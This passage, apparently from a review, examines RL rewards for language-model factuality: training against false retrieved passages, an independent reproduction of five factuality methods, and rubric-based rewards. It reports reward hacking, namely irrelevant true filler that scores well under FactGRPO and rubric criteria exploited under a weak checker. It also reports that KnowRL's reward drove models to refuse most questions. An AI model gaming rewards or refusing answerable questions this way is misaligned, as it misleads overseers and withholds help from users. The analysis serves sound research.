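Plain GRPO with this reward helps. The paper's own method, Knowledgeable-R1, also has the model answer each question without the passages. Training then treats these remembered answers as candidates for the prompt that includes the passages, and compares them with the answers the model wrote after reading. If the passage is false and the memory is right, the remembered answer scores higher. The method also reduces the penalty on remembered answers that score lower, so that training on helpful passages does not teach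 the model to stop using its memory.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ConFiQA's three types of question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, true passages | Qwen2.5-7B, false passages | Llama-3.1-8B, true passages | Llama-3.1-8B, false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, untrained | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 |
| With passages, untrained | 68.8 | 10.9 | 67.8 | 21.4 |
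| GRPO | 78.3 | 24.2 | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 | 78.0 | 47.0 |

Both methods made the models more accurate with false passages and with true ones. Models trained with Knowledgeable-R1 scored one or two points lower than those trained with GRPO on true passages, and eight to thirteen points higher on false ones. With false passages, they also scored higher than the untrained models did without passages. Ignoring the passages cannot explain this, so training must also have improved the models' recall or the form of their answers, or taught them to recognise how ConFiQA alters its facts.

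Unreliable documents can still help a model that knows few of the answers. If half the passages were false, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B would be right about 40 percent of the time with passages and 28 percent without them. A model that knew most of the answers would do better without the passages.

Plain GRPO has to sample an answer that contradicts the passage before it can reinforce one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a similar choice in a puzzle world, where small models had to decide when to abandon a familiar tool that had stopped working. When the training data used before reinforcement learning included the switch in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and training made the switch even rarer. With four to eight times as much training,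 15 of 20 runs at 1 in 232 learned it. A model that almost never contradicts its documents might need similarly long training, or a method like Knowledgeable-R1 that supplies the missing attempts, although nobody has tested whether the puzzle results hold for retrieved text.

Huang and colleagues generate the attempts differently. They ask the model to argue for the correct source, then lie to it about which source is right so that it argues for the wrong one. DPO trains the model to prefer the first argument. This raised Llama-3-8B's performance by 8.9 percent on average and also helped on question sets not used in training.

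A correctness term in the reward does not help if the grounding term outweighs it. Under the rewards in MedAgent-R1 and EvidenceRL, a wrong answer that the evidence supports well can score higher than a correct answer that the evidence strongly contradicts. If the passage is false, both rewards would therefore train the model to repeat the falsehood. A small grounding weight, like the one in GLoC-EHR, avoids this problem but does less to discourage invented justifications.

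The correctness term also has to apply to questions that come with documents. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct short answers and, separately, long answers in which the reference text supports every claim. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported long answers rose from 47.1 to 82.4 percent, while the number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5. But the correctness reward never applies to the long answers, so it could not discourage false claims that the reference text supports. The study did not test false reference texts.

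### Scoring sources and reporting conflicts

Another remedy is to judge the source before the model relies on it. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability weight for its source type. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48 to 72 percent. The test favoured the method, because labels on the documents identified the unreliable sources. *TrustRAG* filters out suspicious documents before the model answers, which raised accuracy on the Reddit questions from 27.3 to 72.2 percent.

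These methods change what the model reads without changing its training reward. A reward could use the same weights, giving less credit for support from a doubtful page, but it would need a trustworthy reliability estimate for every page. The experiments in *ReliableRAG* (2026) reflect this difficulty. They plant three false documents for each question and test the method both with ideal credibility scores, 10 for Wikipedia and 1 for the planted text, and with scores that a model assigns.

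A model could instead report the conflict and let the user decide. For example, it could write, "According to this page, aspirin halves the risk, but a large trial found no significant difference." That statement is true even though the page is wrong, and it passes the test of support that Rashkin and colleagues proposed because each half names its source.

So far the evidence for this remedy comes from system design and evaluation, not from training that rewards models for reporting conflicts. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) trains a small set of added inputs that give the model signals about conflicts as it writes. *ConflictRAG* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini annotate conflicts in its answers, and scores systems with weights of 0.35 for correctness, 0.25 for detecting conflicts, 0.25 for resolving them appropriately and 0.15 for fidelity to the source. The paper describes this score as a diagnostic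 that favours systems with a dedicated conflict detector, like its own.

If such a score were used as a reward, training would need to include examples in which the sources agree. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by reporting a conflict every time. Results on a related task suggest that the choice of examples also matters. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained models to answer when a passage was sufficient and to abstain when it was not. When the two kinds of passage came from different question sets, the models learned to recognise the question set, and some became very good at answering but failed at abstaining, or the reverse. Pairing each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage gave the best results in most cases.

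## An independent reproduction of five factuality methods

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the rewards, and each group chose its own model, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods. They rebuilt each method's training as closely as they could, applied all five to one base model, and scored the resulting models with the same tests.

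### The five rewards

- FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, uses DPO. For fact-seeking instructions it prefers the answer with the higher factual precision, and for other instructions the one that follows the instruction better.
- *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers as good or bad instead of pairing them. A good answer has an F₁ score above the model's own average, and each sentence also gets a label of its own.
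- Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, give 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They add a point for correct formatting, plus the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports.
- Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers consistently. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus a term between −2 and 2 that depends on this estimate.
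- FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues use for Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance.

FAITH's second term depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every answer to that question. Although it looks like a reward for honesty, it doesn't favor one answer over another.

### Published and reproduced results

None of the five methods reproduced in full. In the table, "ordinary training" means the same pipeline without the factuality changes, and the KnowRL figures leave out questions the model declined to answer.

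| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision, ordinary training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F₁ after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
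| FactGRPO, AlpacaFact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, average gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's factual advantage at about half its published size. They also confirmed the observation that had motivated FLAME, that ordinary preference training makes biographies less accurate. Lin and colleagues had reported that their method did not reduce helpfulness, but in the reproduction a judge clearly preferred the ordinary model. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes, which may account for some of the loss.

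FactAlign gave mixed results. The model its developers released beats its base model by 2.7 points of F₁. It makes about as many claims per answer as the base model, with 19 percent fewer unsupported ones and 6 percent more supported ones. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model themselves, that model got worse. They had left out the general-purpose preference data used in the original training, and they suspect that the published gain depends on that data.

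KnowRL's released model was nearly three times as accurate as its base model on the questions it attempted, because it declined to answer most questions. Out of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the base model attempted 449 and got nine right, while the KnowRL model attempted 35 and got two right. Accuracy on attempted questions is therefore a misleading measure here, and makes KnowRL appear to reproduce very well.

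The KnowRL paper contains a milder version of the same result. On 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 percent and refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent, which means that the model got five questions right both before and after training. Ren and colleagues also trained it with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
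| Format and supported reasoning | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and correct answer or refusal | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All of these | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All of these, with refusals penalised | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the model a point for refusing. The reward for supported reasoning made wrong answers more common when Ren and colleagues used it without the answer reward. Adding it to the other rewards reduced wrong answers by only three percentage points (nine questions), and on a Chinese version of the test it raised them from 41.0 to 58.3 percent.

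The reward favours refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, the average reward for attempting an answer is 2p − (1−p), or 3p − 1. The reward for refusing is 1, so answering has a higher expected reward only when p is above two thirds. In TruthRL, which gives 0 for a refusal, the threshold is one half.

Whether a model learns this shortcut seems to depend on the training settings. The model ended training refusing 97 to 100 percent of questions when Amatya and colleagues used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the paper's, or skipped the preliminary fine-tuning. With the paper's learning rate and the fine-tuning, it refused 0.2 percent. They also fixed a bug that had hidden much of the model's reasoning from the fact checker, but this did not prevent the collapse into refusals.

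### All five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They trained only small adapters, which are weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. The biography F₁ in the last column counts only supported claims that are relevant to the question.

| Method | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, correct | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F₁ |
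|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two of the improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in biography F₁ with irrelevant claims removed. This gain is small, and it is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 claims instead of 20.

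The other was an artefact of length. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies once irrelevant claims were removed, but its biographies averaged three words. Dong and colleagues fine-tune the model on short reference answers to quiz questions before PPO, and this stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to three. FAITH also never declines a question, although Dong and colleagues list refusing questions the model can't answer among their aims. The same stage is probably the reason, since the reference answers include no refusals.

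FactGRPO's wrong answers on SimpleQA more than tripled, but its reward did not cause the increase. The model was already wrong about as often (53.0 percent) after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

The reward did have the weakness that Meta's researchers had tried to fix with their relevance judge. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This scored 0.93 on the factuality term, far more than a typical attempt at a real biography would. (That model came from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but the term adds at most 0.1, too little to reverse the order.)

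Amatya and colleagues found such filler (true but irrelevant claims) in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies, and they present this as reward hacking. But 36 percent was at the low end for the methods that wrote full-length answers, which had filler in 36 to 46 percent of their biographies. Although the reward gives credit for filler, this training run evidently had not taught the model to produce more of it.

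### What the negative result can overturn

The reproduction trained Meta's method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the roughly 3,700 Meta used, and did not update all of the model's weights, whereas Meta did. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Because the model had barely learned to earn the reward, this run provides little evidence about how the reward affects a model that has learned to earn it. The reproduction therefore doesn't refute Meta's gains of about 20 points on the same two test sets, though nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

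On the short-answer tests, preference training or reinforcement learning changed accuracy by no more than 0.7 points compared with the supervised stage before it. With effects this small, the comparison may have been too weak to support Amatya and colleagues' conclusion that it matters little whether training is online or offline.

The reproduction also implemented several methods incompletely. FLAME mainly recommends that a model learn facts from its own answers, but in the common test the model learned from answers by Llama-2-70B. The reproduction of FAITH omitted the final stage, in which a second model corrects answers using retrieved passages. Amatya and colleagues trained with each method only once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

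The reproduction team contacted the researchers behind all five methods, and only the FAITH group had replied by publication. It supplied some missing training data and confirmed that it had lost one of the configuration files. The other groups do not appear to have responded publicly.

The study shows that these recipes do not reliably transfer to another model on a modest budget. It also undermines the claims that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness and that KnowRL's higher SimpleQA score reflects better use of what the model knows. It did not test MedAgent-R1, EvidenceRL, Binary RAR, Authored-Sentence Credit or T-Tech's reward, so it has no direct bearing on them. Some of those were designed to avoid the faults the study describes, but most of the evidence for them comes from their designers.

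### How the evidence source changes the score

Many evaluation choices affected scores more than the training did. When Amatya and colleagues ran the checker twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. FAITH's precision on AlpacaFact was 10 percent if answers without claims counted as zero, and 78 percent if they were left out.

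The source of evidence mattered most for biographies. Amatya and colleagues first checked each claim against web search results. When they checked the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full-length answers (from 35.1 to 14.0 percent for the untrained model). The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The ranking also changed, and FactGRPO now scored significantly higher than the untrained model. The study's main conclusion, that no method clearly helped, therefore depends partly on which source the claims are checked against.

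To find out how often the checker was wrong, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, using the same search results and without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, the checker was correct on 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. The search results supported the other 35 percent of those rejected claims.

These errors substantially affect the count of supported claims. The untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography, of which the checker accepted 12.0. At the audit's error rates, about 17 would have had support. This estimate is rough because the two annotators agreed on only 78 percent of the claims, and the error rates leave out the rest. It also excludes true claims for which the search found no evidence, since the annotators counted those as unsupported too.

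In an evaluation, such errors make every model look worse. In a reward, they also change what the model learns to write. Take an answer with S accepted claims out of T, scored by Meta's factuality term, S/(T+1). If the checker would accept a further claim with probability a, adding the claim raises the expected score exactly when

$$a > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

which means when a is higher than the answer's current score. Whether the claim is true matters only through its effect on a. Suppose the current score is 0.7. A true fact about a little-known person, of a kind that the checker accepts half the time, lowers the expected score, so training will tend to remove it.

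These errors are unlikely to average out over training, because searches find less about obscure subjects. A model trained on the checker's verdicts would learn to leave out obscure facts even when it could state them correctly. With Wikipedia as the only source, it would also learn to leave out true details that the article doesn't mention.

### Whether a stronger checker would be enough

A natural response is to use a better checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, tested how much this helps with a related kind of reward, based on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, for example that a medical answer should name at least three symptoms. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

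Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three graders rejected, which they call the exploitation rate. The table also shows how the model's overall quality changed on a seven-point scale, as rated by judges who did not see the rubric.

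| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak checker, exploitation grew during training, and it grew the same way in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong checker, it stayed low and roughly constant. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. Scores under the weak checker peaked at step 200 and then declined, while scores under the strong checker kept their gains to the end of training.

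The two checkers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. A checker of factual claims could easily make the last mistake by accepting a passage about the right person as evidence for a claim the passage doesn't support.

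Even with the strong checker, the answers got worse in important ways. On the medical questions, the same three judge models preferred the trained model's answers in 85.8 percent of cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's in 78.4 percent when they didn't. Without the rubric, they gave the trained model higher marks for completeness (5.63 against 4.56 out of 7) but lower marks for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85), relevance (4.82 against 5.91) and conciseness (2.80 against 5.71).

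The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90 percent of their weight was on what an answer should contain, and less than 4 percent was on whether its statements were correct. Answers nearly tripled in length during training and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not retrain the model with different rubrics.

The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral either. They were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes a verdict against long answers more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once and had no human experts rate the trained models' answers.

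This kind of rubric rewards coverage more than grounding, so the results do not transfer directly to a reward that checks every claim. They are consistent with what happened at T-Tech, where rewarding coverage alone increased hallucination. The limit they reveal also applies to grounding rewards, because a better checker reduces wrong verdicts but cannot penalise a fault that the reward does not test for. Even a perfect fact checker, for example, would give full credit for the description of what garden designers do.

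Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria that penalise errors, or updating the rubric as the model changes. Other groups have tried different remedies. Rubric Dropout, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model isn't always optimising against the same list. RubricArmor itself looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.
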